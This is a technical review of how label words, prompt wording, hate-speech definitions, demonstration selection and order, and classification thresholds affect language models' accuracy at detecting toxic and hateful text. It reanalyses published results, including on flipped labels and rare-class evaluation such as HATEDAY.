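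The prompt listed the permitted labels, and the researchers tried between 31 and 248 sets of synonyms for them on each stance dataset. The best and worst sets differed by more than 0.1 in F1 for every model and dataset. The largest gap was on ibmcs, a two-class dataset, where Llama 3.1's macro-F1 ranged from 0.300 to 0.898. With the dataset's own labels, "pro" and "con", its macro-F1 was 0.759.

The average on ibmcs was .805, so most synonyms worked well and .300 was an outlier. Some of the worst results came from a model strongly favoring one label. Flan-T5, for instance, nearly always chose "support" on one dataset when the alternatives were "deny" and "neither". These extremes show how much an unlucky choice of label words can hurt performance, but they overstate the typical effect of replacing one reasonable word with another.

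The order of the labels usually mattered less. Reordering them changed the score by .015 to .158 on average, depending on the model and dataset, with the largest change for Llama 3.1. For the best sets of words, reordering never raised the score by as much as .1, but it could lower it by more than .2. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a smaller effect for Claude 3, a tuned model, whose accuracy on six emotion labels was .542 with a variation of .004 across five orders.

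Making the labels more detailed, such as replacing "agree" with "agree with the claim", also had little effect. The average change was below .1 in nearly every case. The researchers then explained in the prompt when to use each label, but this did not close the gap to the best words in any of their tests. On one dataset, it raised Llama 3's worst score from .388 to .560 but lowered Flan-T5's from .487 to .378.

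Competition between wordings can't explain much of this, because the prompt listed the labels and the models nearly always used them. When Li and colleagues added the probabilities of synonyms to those of the original labels, most scores hardly changed. Their own explanation involves the activations in the model's last layer. They measured the kurtosis of these values,

$$K = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(N-\mu)^4]}{\left(\mathbb{E}[(N-\mu)^2]\right)^2}$$

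where N is a neuron's activation and μ is the mean. Kurtosis is high when a few neurons have extreme values. Label sets with lower kurtosis tended to score better, although the correlation was at most about −0.6 and sometimes close to zero.

This suggests a method, called LOADS, for choosing label words without labelled data. It computes the kurtosis for each set of words on 100 unlabelled texts and chooses the set with the lowest value. On the ibmcs test set, this raised Llama 3.1's macro-F1 from .678 to .886. But on another dataset, it lowered the score of Flan-T5-xxl, a larger version, from .781 to .691.

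The method tended to select the same words for a given model across datasets, but different words for different models. The best label words therefore seem to depend on the model as well as the task, since words that simply described the categories better would probably have been selected for more of the models. A pair that works for one base model on toxic comments may fail for another.

### Prompts that don't state the task

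The continuation "This text is" gives no instructions and doesn't mention the permitted answers. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from vague prompts of this kind. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and LLaMA-2-13B. The tasks, none of which involved toxicity, were classifying film reviews (SST2), classifying news by topic (AG News) and answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU).

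For each task, they compared ten vague prompts with ten that contained instructions. They took or adapted the prompts from earlier studies and had GPT-4o generate new ones where they found too few. A vague prompt for film reviews might end "Overall, my feedback to the film is", while one with instructions might ask for the sentiment and list "negative" and "positive" as the options. The table shows results for the base models, scored by the probabilities of the label words. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations across the ten prompts.

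| Base model and task | Probability on label words, vague | Probability on label words, instructions | Accuracy, vague | Accuracy, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1, film reviews | 2.5% | 52.6% | 69.2% (7.3) | 85.4% (4.3) |
| LLaMA-3.2, film reviews | 0.8% | 39.2% | 82.6% (5.1) | 77.6% (11.9) |
| LLaMA-3.1, MMLU | 7.5% | 21.5% | 43.6% (14.4) | 57.0% (0.6) |
| LLaMA-2, MMLU | 3.1% | 4.7% | 37.6% (12.3) | 41.6% (2.2) |
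| LLaMA-2, news topics | 0.03% | 6.2% | 60.5% (7.6) | 49.4% (3.8) |

With vague prompts, the models gave almost no probability to the label words. Adding instructions raised this probability in every case, but the effect on sensitivity varied. For LLaMA-3.1, the standard deviation fell by about 40% on film reviews and by 96% on MMLU. For LLaMA-3.2 on film reviews, the standard deviation more than doubled and accuracy fell by five points, even though the label words had about fifty times as much probability as before. Accuracy on news topics fell for all three base models.

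Prompts that put more probability on the label words tended to give more accurate results than other prompts of the same kind. The correlation between this probability and accuracy was 0.757 for LLaMA-3.1 but only 0.337 for LLaMA-2. A low probability is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the result is bad. For example, LLaMA-3.2 was 82.6% accurate on film reviews with less than 1% of the probability on the two label words.

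The improvement on MMLU is large because three of the ten vague prompts stop after the question and its choices, without anything like "Answer:", so a base model is unlikely to continue with a letter. LLaMA-3.1 was only 22.4% accurate on the vague prompts where it put less than average probability on the letters, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. It was 52.7% accurate on the others, not far below its accuracy on the prompts with instructions. This resembles the severe drop that Schick and colleagues saw when they removed "Question:" and "Answer:".

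The comparison also favours the prompts with instructions because they are more alike. All ten for film reviews end with "Sentiment:" and all ten for MMLU end with "Answer:", whereas the vague prompts end in many different ways. Some of the drop in standard deviation could come from this similarity. Testing instructions with equally varied endings would separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of similar endings.

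Tuned models also scored lower and less consistently with vague prompts, because tuning alone doesn't enable a model to identify the intended task. On MMLU, the tuned LLaMA-3.1 averaged 51.2% with vague prompts and had a standard deviation of 20.7 points, compared with 68.9% and 0.7 points when the prompt contained instructions.

The usual toxicity questions fall between these two kinds of prompt. For example, "Does the above text contain rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language?" states the task but doesn't list the permitted answers. The results for LLaMA suggest that adding "Answer yes or no" could make some base models more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

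### Adding a definition of hate speech

If a label such as "hateful" is ambiguous, stating a definition should make the task clearer. Schick and colleagues tried alternative descriptions, and Wang and Chang adapted their prompts to each dataset, but both changed the question and the definition together. More recent studies add or change only the definition, but they use instruction-tuned models.

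Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 20 definitions and identified 14 elements in them, such as the target, the attacked attribute and exceptions. They then wrote standard phrases for most of these elements and combined them into new definitions, so that definitions sharing an element described it in the same words. They tested the new definitions on three datasets, including HateCheck, a collection of short artificial statements covering 29 types of hateful and harmless content.

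| Tuned model | Macro-F1 on HateCheck, no definition | HateCheck's own definition | Best constructed definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | .848 | .767 | .801 |
| Mistral-7B | .786 | .751 | .817 |
| Flan-T5-XL | .722 | .760 | .763 |

HateCheck's own definition helped only Flan-T5. With it, Llama-3's score fell eight points because the model called more harmless statements hateful, although it missed fewer hateful ones. On another dataset, using that dataset's definition raised Llama-3's score from .721 to .739, so the effect depends on the data as well as the model.

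Melis and colleagues suggest that Llama-3 may have scored high without a definition partly because HateCheck was in its training data. If so, adding a definition could have disrupted its recall of memorized answers rather than worsened its concept of hate speech. Flan-T5, which the researchers are certain was not trained on these datasets, did better with a definition on all three.

*Evaluating the Impact of Explicit Hate Speech Definitions* (Santos, 2026), a small study for a bachelor's thesis, also found that definitions made Llama-3's answers worse on HateCheck. It tested one compressed version of the tuned Llama-3-8B on 3,728 statements, either without a definition or with one from Bulgarian law or Reddit's rules. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of hate and the label of 0 or 1, rose from 0.104 without a definition to 0.158 with the Bulgarian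 law and 0.156 with the Reddit rule. Lower scores are better, and giving every statement a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25.

Santos also reports that answers were less consistent when the prompt included a definition. Across simulated reruns, two answers to the same statement agreed 95.8% of the time without a definition, 93.4% with the Bulgarian law and 95.2% with the Reddit rule. But the simulation drew answers at random from the probabilities of a single run. If the model gives one answer probability p, two draws agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², whether or not the answer is right. The agreement rate therefore measures the model's confidence, not how its answers would change with another wording or another run.

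The model's confidence depended on batch size. When Santos gave the model one statement at a time, one of the two answers had a probability near zero for 94.2% of the statements. Processing the statements in batches of 32 removed this problem. The thesis is weak evidence about definitions in general because it tested only one model and the setup had such a strong effect. *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection* tests three other small tuned models on HateCheck and also reports that definitions don't reliably help.

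One reason may be that models rely more on a label's name than on its definition. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) tested this with the tuned models Mistral-7B and Llama-8B on a political-science task. Both did worse when neutral names such as "LABEL_1" replaced the labels, and when the labels were swapped so that each had another label's definition. A model that followed the definitions would have done equally well in every version. On a toxicity test, a model that relies on label names might keep using its ordinary sense of "hateful" whatever definition the prompt contains.

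### A misread word or a different definition

When a model and the annotators disagree, the model may have misread the label word or applied another reasonable definition. Schick and colleagues' smaller GPT-2 models probably misread the label, since they were at chance with "toxic language" but did better with a description. Xiong (2026), in *Which definition of hate speech*, found a clearer case of misreading in tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. These models identified the targets of hate speech well but classified almost all hostile speech as meeting a criterion called dominance.

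A different definition can cause just as many errors without any misreading. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues merged the offensive and hateful tweets from 2017 into one class, which made up 83.2% of the total, and used "hateful" as a label word for it. A model that recognised hate speech perfectly in the narrow sense would answer "hateful" only for the 5.8% of tweets labelled as hate speech. Against the merged labels, its accuracy would be 22.6% and its F1 0.13.

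Its AUC would be only 0.53 if it gave all the other tweets the same score. A real model would probably score offensive tweets higher than harmless ones, which would raise the AUC. But AUC doesn't remove the effect of disagreements over definitions as it does the effect of a constant answer prior, because a model that ranks comments correctly by one definition can rank them poorly by another.

Santos's test may contain errors of this kind. The first of the two Bulgarian articles covers only race, nationality and ethnic origin, but HateCheck also includes statements about gay people. A model that followed the article literally would judge that it doesn't cover some statements that HateCheck labels as hateful. The Brier score could therefore be higher partly because the model followed the article as written.

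Other answers are wrong under any ordinary definition of hate speech. HateCheck includes statements that quote a hateful remark to condemn it, and Melis and colleagues found that Llama-3 misclassified 93.75% of these. The model seems to have classified them by the quoted words rather than by the speaker's purpose in quoting them.

Changing the definition can reduce some errors. When Melis and colleagues specified in the definition that content can be offensive without being hateful, Mistral's error rate on misleading but harmless statements fell from 34.8% to 23.3%. Adding that hate can be implicit reduced its error rate on a separate group of hateful statements from 18.8% to 15.7%. Mistral could apparently make these distinctions but did not do so by default.

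Comparing the same model's answers under several definitions can help separate failures of understanding from disagreements, because errors that disappear under one definition are more likely to be disagreements. *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* tested two tuned models with seven definitions. Overall scores stayed fairly stable, but the errors differed. Statements that depend on context remained difficult under every definition, so those errors are more likely to be failures of understanding.

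The reference labels do not perfectly reflect the annotators' definition either. *DefVerify* (2024) examined six hate-speech datasets and found that models trained on most of them failed to recognise things that the dataset's own definition explicitly mentions. The training labels may not have followed the definition consistently. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests looking for errors that several models share, since these point to a problem in the written instructions or the reference labels rather than in one model. But models with similar training data could also share a misreading, so a person still has to read the disputed texts.

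Another option is to replace the disputed word with narrower questions. *xList-Hate* (2026) divides hate speech into a checklist of such questions, which a language model answers separately. With a base model, a researcher could ask whether a comment targets a group and whether it contains a threat, then combine the answers according to each dataset's definition. This would show which part of the definition causes the disagreement, though each question would have its own answer prior.

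## Experiments that change the examples in the prompt

Demonstrations show a base model the expected format and how the annotators labelled similar texts. They can also push the model towards one answer, depending on how the researcher picks and arranges the examples. Chiu and colleagues' results were an early sign of this in toxicity prompts, as they varied considerably between sets of demonstrations.

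### Order and balance in sentiment prompts

The best-known measurements of this instability use film reviews. Zhao and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled reviews and asked it to classify another as positive or negative. They drew ten sets of four and tried all 24 orders of each. Reordering the same four reviews could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. With only two reviews in the prompt, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative one came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

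The researchers trace the instability to three biases. One is majority-label bias, a preference for the label that appears most often in the prompt. Another is recency bias, a preference for labels near the end, which can be stronger than majority-label bias. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although half were positive.

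Common-token bias is a preference for words that are frequent in the training text. On a balanced set of 14 topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and how often it chose a label correlated with the label's frequency on the web at 0.67. Guo and Yuan's tests showed that frequency poorly predicts a model's preference when there are only two labels.

All three biases mostly change the answer prior, so a different threshold or Zhao and colleagues' correction can undo much of their effect. On film reviews, the standard deviation in accuracy between sets of four demonstrations fell from 10.2 points with the small GPT-3 to 3.3 with the 175-billion-parameter version. But on news topics it was 10.9 points even with the larger model.

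### Selecting demonstrations for offensive posts

Majority-label bias is a particular risk in toxicity detection because toxic texts are often rare. The Gopher researchers avoided it by making half of their demonstrations toxic. Prabhumoye, Kocielnik and colleagues measured how much this choice matters in *Few-shot Instruction Prompts for Pretrained Language Models to Detect Social Biases* (2021). They tested two Megatron base models, with 1.3 and 8.3 billion parameters, and MT-NLG, a 530-billion-parameter base model that HELM lists as TNLG v2.

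Each prompt contained 32 labelled posts followed by the post to judge. Every post was followed by a question such as "Does this post contain offensive language?" and the word "Answer:". The model's answer was "Yes" or "No", whichever had the higher probability. Most tests used SBIC, whose human annotators marked whether a post was offensive, intentionally insulting, lewd, or offensive to a group.

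One experiment compared three ways of choosing the 32 demonstrations from about 35,000 training posts: drawing all 32 at random, drawing 16 at random from each class, and taking the 16 from each class that shared the most distinctive words with the post to be judged. On the lewd task, where only 9.6% of test posts are positive, MT-NLG's F1 was 7.5 with random demonstrations, 32.7 with balanced ones and 41.1 with balanced, similar ones. The reported AUC rose from 51.8 to 73.3 and then 78.5.

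That AUC is probably not the one defined earlier, because Prabhumoye and colleagues seem to have computed it from the yes-or-no answers instead of the scores. They report an AUC even for a word list, which only gives yes-or-no answers. The smallest model, which found no lewd posts at all with random demonstrations, got 49.8. Computed this way, AUC equals balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes:

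$$A = \frac{t + (1 - f)}{2}$$

where t is the share of positive posts that the model flags and f is the share of negative posts that it flags. This figure depends on the threshold. Since F1 also depends only on t, f and the share of positive posts, one can work out t and f from the two published scores. The table does this for MT-NLG and gives t followed by f.

| Task | Positive posts | Random | Balanced | Balanced and similar |
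|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 57.8% | 80%, 29% | 78%, 25% | 83%, 26% |
| Intentional insult | 53.1% | 77%, 31% | 82%, 31% | 85%, 32% |
| Offensive to a group | 41.1% | 59%, 16% | 81%, 32% | 84%, 30% |
| Lewd | 9.6% | 4%, 0.4% | 79%, 32% | 79%, 22% |

Balancing had little effect on the first two tasks, where random demonstrations are already nearly balanced. On the lewd task, the model went from almost always answering "No" to flagging most lewd posts and a third of the others. If lewd posts are as rare in the training data as in the test data, a random prompt has about three lewd examples among its 32, and one prompt in 25 has none.

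MT-NLG could probably distinguish lewd posts from other posts even with random demonstrations. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the rates in the bottom row imply true AUCs of about 0.73, 0.81 and 0.87. These estimates are rough, especially the one for random demonstrations, which depends on a few extreme scores. They suggest that balancing helped mainly by shifting the answer prior, and that choosing similar posts improved the ranking further.

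With similar demonstrations, MT-NLG had a higher F1 than a GPT-2 fine-tuned on SBIC for every task except lewdness, where the fine-tuned model reached 80.7. These results are more convincing than Schick and colleagues' because they cover a whole test set with human labels, including the ambiguous posts. The same model was only about 60% accurate on CivilComments in HELM, but the question, demonstrations and comments all differed.

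MT-NLG sometimes favored one answer even when the demonstrations were balanced. One task in HASOC, a second dataset, asks whether an offensive post insults or threatens someone in particular. With balanced random demonstrations, the model's macro-F1 on this task was .30. The published scores imply that it answered "Yes" for only 21% of the targeted posts and 16% of the untargeted ones. Always answering "Yes" would have scored .46, because 85% of the posts are targeted.

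### What similar examples give away

Demonstrations similar to the post being classified can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is, because a program can classify an insulting post by its resemblance to other insulting posts without any concept of an insult. Prabhumoye and colleagues tested this with a simple rule that counts the words the post shares with the demonstrations of each class and picks the class with more overlap.

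On the task about intentional insults, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 65.0%. Given the same demonstrations, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 63.2% and the 8.3-billion-parameter model 66.5%, so neither did much better than the rule. MT-NLG scored 76.6%.

The rule did much better when the researchers compared posts by meaning, using a separate sentence encoder. On its own, it scored 79.4%, more than MT-NLG's 77.6% with the same demonstrations. The researchers then chose demonstrations so that both classes were about equally similar to the post. The rule's score fell to 23.5%, which means that the tiny remaining differences in similarity usually favoured the wrong class. MT-NLG's score fell only to 74.2%, so the largest model was doing more than matching each post to its nearest neighbours.

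### Removing parts of the prompt

Prabhumoye and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt on the insult task. Leaving out the question, which they call the definition, changed balanced accuracy only slightly, from 76.6% to 74.8% for MT-NLG and from 66.5% to 67.7% for the middle model. With 32 labelled examples in the prompt, the question adds little information. However, MT-NLG answered "Yes" less often without it, flagging 67% of the insults instead of 85%, and 17% of the other posts instead of 32%.

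Removing the demonstrations' texts while keeping their labels and the question reduced the two smaller models' accuracy to 50.6% and 52.7%, close to guessing. MT-NLG fell only to about 62.7%. The paper's table gives 52.69% for it, but the 18.17% drop in the same row implies 62.69%. The researchers conclude that the example texts matter as much as their labels. The texts seem essential for the smallest model, which flagged 72% of insults and 70% of other posts without them. MT-NLG still flagged about 81% of insults and 56% of other posts, so it could recognise some insults without the texts. The texts accounted for roughly half of its advantage over guessing.

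### Flipping the labels

Prabhumoye and colleagues then gave the models wrong labels on the same task. In one version, they flipped every label, so each insult had the answer "No" and every other post had "Yes". In another, they flipped half the labels, which left no reliable connection between the posts and the answers. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Model | Demonstrations | Correct | Half flipped | All flipped |
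|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron 1.3B | Balanced | 58.0% | 50.8% | 44.5% |
| Megatron 1.3B | Balanced and similar | 63.2% | 52.6% | 42.8% |
| Megatron 8.3B | Balanced | 64.9% | 56.6% | 48.5% |
| Megatron 8.3B | Balanced and similar | 66.5% | 54.0% | 39.3% |
| MT-NLG | Balanced | 75.6% | 63.8% | 44.7% |
| MT-NLG | Balanced and similar | 76.6% | 61.1% | 38.1% |

The researchers describe these results as robustness to wrong labels, since the models still identified insults more than a third of the time when every label was flipped. But random guessing would identify half of them. With flipped labels and similar demonstrations, MT-NLG flagged 42% of the insults and 66% of the other posts, for an average accuracy of 38% across the two groups. Its accuracy would have stayed at 76.6% if the flipped labels had had no effect, and would have fallen to 23.4% if it had followed them as well as it followed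 the correct ones. The actual drop was almost three-quarters of that difference.

A score of 38.1% also shows that the model was still separating the posts, since reversing all its answers would have given 61.9%. A change in the answer prior can't explain this result. If insults generally score higher than other posts, a larger share of them lies above any threshold, so balanced accuracy can't fall below 50%. The flipped demonstrations must have reversed part of the ranking, so the prompt helped determine which group of posts the model called insulting.

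It is less clear that the model had already learned the distinction. The word-matching rule, which scored 65.0% with correct labels, would score 35.0% with flipped ones, so copying labels from similar posts could explain the whole reversal. The balanced random demonstrations are a fairer test because they were not chosen to resemble the post. With these, MT-NLG fell to 44.7%. That is too far below 50% to be chance on a test set of nearly 4,700 posts, but it is only a weak reversal.

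Flipping half of the labels gives better evidence of prior knowledge. The demonstrations then contained no usable information about which posts were insults, but MT-NLG still scored 63.8%, so it must have relied on an association between the question and insulting language that it had learned in training. The smallest model scored 50.8% with half the labels flipped, so its 58.0% with correct labels came entirely from the demonstrations.

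### Which models follow flipped labels

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, argue that only large models can follow labels used against their usual meaning. They used 16 demonstrations per class on six two-class tasks, including ETHOS. When they flipped every label in the demonstrations, the base model PaLM's average accuracy fell as low as 31%, but GPT-3's fell only to about 50%. The instruction-tuned versions of PaLM also did not fall below chance. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes a model rely more on a label's usual meaning.

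Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, dispute the claim about model size. They tested LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon, mostly base versions, on nine tasks, including detecting hate speech from a white supremacist forum. They used as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt and found that even the smaller models changed their predictions when the labels changed.

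The usual meaning of the labels still affected the models, which were less certain of their answers with flipped labels than with correct ones. Adding demonstrations did not close this gap, which levelled off before the prompt was full. When Kossen and colleagues used correct labels in one half of the demonstrations and flipped labels in the other, the models tended to follow the labelling in whichever half came last. This differs from Zhao and colleagues' recency bias because the models favoured the most recent rule for assigning labels, whichever label it produced.

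A later test on ETHOS also found that a small base model can follow flipped labels, although Krishna Kumar (2025), who ran the test, says the opposite. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* asked models to answer "HATE" or "NOT_HATE" and drew new random demonstrations for each comment. The table shows the accuracy of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Demonstrations | Base, correct labels | Base, flipped labels | Tuned, correct labels | Tuned, flipped labels |
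|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | – | 66.4% | – |
| 1 | 45.5% | 63.6% | 54.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 52.3% | 62.9% | 58.3% | 59.5% |
| 4 | 69.1% | 50.1% | 62.4% | 58.6% |
| 8 | 75.2% | 34.6% | 66.8% | 53.7% |

Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot learn flipped labels, because their "semantic override rate" was zero in every experiment. This rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. With two labels, no answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model. But the accuracies show that, with eight flipped demonstrations, 65.4% of the base model's answers agreed with the flipped labels.

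The tuned Llama 3.1 was much less affected by flipped demonstrations, as Wei and colleagues would predict, but tuning doesn't always have this effect. The tuned one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fell from 73.0% with eight correct demonstrations to 35.9% with eight flipped ones.

In the top rows, a single flipped demonstration gave the base model much higher accuracy than a single correct one. It seems unlikely that a wrong label improved the model's understanding of hate speech. A change in the answer prior is a more likely cause, but the study reports no AUC to confirm this. Even so, the base model's rise from 40.5% to 75.2% with correct labels can't be read simply as a measure of how much it learned about hate speech from eight examples.

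### Labels that mean nothing

Researchers can also separate prior knowledge from what the demonstrations supply by using labels with no relevant meaning. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, all base models, in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. One of their datasets contains tweets labelled for hate speech. They compared correct labels, random labels and the numbers 0 and 1. With the numbers, the prompt didn't mention hate speech, and the researchers randomly chose for each prompt which number stood for which class.

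The table shows accuracy on this dataset with 32 demonstrations.

| GPT-3 model | Correct labels | Random labels | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (350M) | .53 | .48 | .52 |
| Babbage (1.3B) | .52 | .53 | .58 |
| Curie (6.7B) | .66 | .54 | .59 |
| Davinci (175B) | .66 | .57 | .64 |

Davinci was almost as accurate with numbers as with real labels. Pan and colleagues tested only 150 tweets, so a difference of two points could easily be chance. The model could apparently pick up the distinction from the demonstrations without being told that the task was about hate. Since 32 tweets are very few to learn from, it probably relied on features of hateful language learned in training. But its accuracy with real labels doesn't show that it understood the term "hate speech".

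Random labels test whether the model can apply that term without help from the labels in the demonstrations. Davinci's .57 is only slightly better than guessing and weaker than MT-NLG's 63.8% on insults. In Wei and colleagues' tests on ETHOS with the labels "Foo" and "Bar", PaLM was much more accurate with 62 billion parameters than with eight billion, which suggests that learning the distinction from demonstrations alone requires a fairly large model.

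Wei, Pan and Krishna Kumar all drew a different set of demonstrations for each test example. This keeps one unlucky set from skewing the whole result, but it also hides how much accuracy varies between sets, which Zhao and colleagues measured. It would also make an AUC harder to interpret, because the scores would come from different prompts.

### Order and selection on five toxicity datasets

The most extensive test of demonstration order on toxic language uses only instruction-tuned models. *Learning from Disagreement* (Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco, Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms, 2025) tested six Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on five datasets covering sexism, hate speech and offensive language. Every prompt had ten toxic and ten non-toxic demonstrations, either shuffled or with all the non-toxic ones first.

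With three ways of selecting the demonstrations, this makes 90 comparisons between the two orders. Macro-F1 changed by a median of less than .02, and by .05 or more in 14 of the 90. Order therefore mattered much less than in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. But the researchers tried only one shuffled order per dataset, so they could easily have missed the best and worst orders.

The largest reported change is for Qwen2.5-72B on a set of tweets about Brexit, where macro-F1 rose from .488 in the fixed order to .692 after shuffling. The .488 must be a mistake, because the paper gives an F1 of .453 for the hateful class in the same test. With 18 hateful and 150 harmless tweets, that F1 would require a macro-F1 well above .488.

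A more reliable example comes from a set of 3,057 tweets about politics, protests and COVID-19. Shuffling the demonstrations instead of keeping them in a fixed order lowered the macro-F1 of Llama 3 8B from .690 to .546. The published scores imply that shuffling raised the share of offensive tweets the model flagged from 84% to 97%, and the share of other tweets it flagged from 37% to 66%. The model became much more likely to call a tweet offensive, but these rates don't suggest that it became worse at telling the two kinds apart.

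Recency bias would predict the opposite change, because the fixed order ends with ten toxic examples. Part of the change could come from formatting, since Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco counted unreadable answers as non-toxic. They report that the 3-billion-parameter models tended to do better with shuffled examples and the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with the fixed order. They shuffled only once per dataset, so this difference could reflect the particular orders used.

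They mainly propose selecting demonstrations by how much annotators disagreed about them. They compared posts with the most disagreement, posts near the median disagreement and random posts, and they recommend those near the median, which they call ambiguous. But in four of the five datasets the median disagreement was close to zero, so most of these posts were probably fairly clear cases. The best average macro-F1, .683 for median posts in the fixed order, was also only slightly higher than the .681 for the most disputed posts in shuffled order.

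Including any demonstrations at all made a larger difference for some models. Qwen2.5-72B's macro-F1 on SBIC was .350 without demonstrations and between .771 and .801 with them. But without them, this model often failed to answer in the required format, in up to 84% of cases on the worst dataset, so the demonstrations may have helped mainly by showing it the format.

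## How the choice of threshold changes the result

A researcher can change a model's accuracy without running it again by applying a different threshold to the same scores. For example, GPT-3 would have been 94% accurate with the film-review prompt from Zhao and colleagues if the threshold had been 0.68 instead of 0.5.

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 has the same effect as subtracting 0.75 from the log-odds of every review, so the order of the reviews and the AUC don't change. But 94% is the accuracy at the best possible threshold, and finding it requires labelled reviews.

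### Fitted thresholds and zero-shot claims

Researchers often call a result zero-shot when the prompt contains no demonstrations, even if they used labels elsewhere. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argue instead that every labelled example used to choose a prompt or a setting should count as an example the method has used. They cite the image model CLIP, whose developers tuned the prompts and label names on 1.28 million labelled images before measuring its "zero-shot" accuracy on ImageNet. By the same rule, Schick and colleagues' self-diagnosis test was not zero-shot, because they set the thresholds with a labelled development set.

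A prompt chosen using only a few labelled examples can be a poor one. Perez and colleagues tested nine models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families on retrieving facts, with about 12 candidate prompts per type of fact. When they chose a prompt using only five labelled examples, accuracy was 5 to 7 points lower than with the prompt that did best on held-out data. The chosen prompt also had a 27% chance of being about 13% less accurate than the average one.

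A threshold is only one number, so choosing one should take far fewer labels than choosing a prompt. If scores are normally distributed and the AUC is 0.76, as it is for Gopher, a researcher could set the threshold halfway between the average scores of five toxic and five harmless comments and lose only about one percentage point of accuracy on average, compared with the best threshold.

Testing a threshold on the same texts used to choose it overstates its accuracy. If a model gives random scores to 100 comments, half of them toxic, the best threshold for those comments will be 55.8% accurate on average. With 1,000 comments, the figure is 51.9%. The gains over 50% come from chance and would disappear on new comments.

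Whether a fitted threshold is acceptable depends on the claim. It undermines the claim that a method works without labels. It is much less of a problem for the claim that a base model contains information about toxicity, because a single number can't encode which comments are toxic. If the model's ranking of comments contains no information about toxicity, no threshold will beat a constant answer on new texts. AUC avoids this problem because it uses labels only to evaluate the scores, not to set a threshold.

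### The same verdicts when toxicity is rare

Even a fixed threshold gives different results when the prevalence, the share of comments that are toxic, changes. Suppose a method catches 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 20% of the others. The table shows the results for 1,000 comments as prevalence falls.

| Prevalence | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
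| 50% | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 160 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 5% | 40 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 0.7% | about 6 of 7 | about 199 of 993 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

In every row, the method flags the same share of toxic comments and the same share of harmless ones, and its accuracy is always 80%. F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.29 when only 5% of comments are toxic, because most of the flagged comments are then harmless.

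Part of the loss is avoidable, because the best threshold also depends on prevalence. If the scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, a stricter threshold at 5% prevalence would catch 45% of the toxic comments and flag under 4% of the others, raising F1 from 0.29 to about 0.42. A threshold fitted on a balanced development set would therefore be too low for ordinary comments.

Lipton and colleagues show that if the scores are perfectly calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1. In the example, this means flagging every comment with at least a 21% chance of being toxic. The rule doesn't apply directly to a base model's toxicity score, since a score of 0.21 doesn't generally mean a 21% chance.

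### Hate speech on an ordinary day

Hate speech is much rarer on social media than in most test sets. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 240,000 tweets from September 21, 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three annotators labelled each tweet, and on average 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

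The study doesn't directly test base models. Tonneau and colleagues evaluated classifiers trained on hate speech, Perspective's score for identity attacks, and two eight-billion-parameter language models, Aya 23 and Llama 3.1. They asked each language model three times whether a tweet was "hateful" or "non-hateful" and used the share of "hateful" answers as its score. Aya 23 is instruction-tuned. The paper doesn't specify the version of Llama 3.1, but the prompt asks for only the predicted class, which suits a tuned version better.

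The measure was average precision, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of positive examples in the dataset. Across models, languages and countries, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic hate-speech datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. For Llama 3.1 in English, the three figures were 88.5%, 38.8% and 4.6%.

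Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the usual tests greatly overestimate how well these models detect hate speech in practice. That is right if performance means the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, but the models may not rank real tweets much worse than test texts. With the normal distributions assumed above, the method in the table would have an average precision of about 0.88 at 50% prevalence, 0.41 at 5% and 0.13 at 0.7%, while its AUC would stay at 0.88. The rarity of hateful tweets alone could cause a drop in average precision almost as large as the one between HateCheck and the random tweets.

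Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Llama 3.1's average precision was 13.4% on tweets from India and 1.5% on tweets from Kenya, but hateful tweets were at least eight times as common in the Indian sample, so the gap is weak evidence that the model understands Indian tweets better. The Kenyan figure is also very uncertain because that sample contained only 31 hateful tweets.

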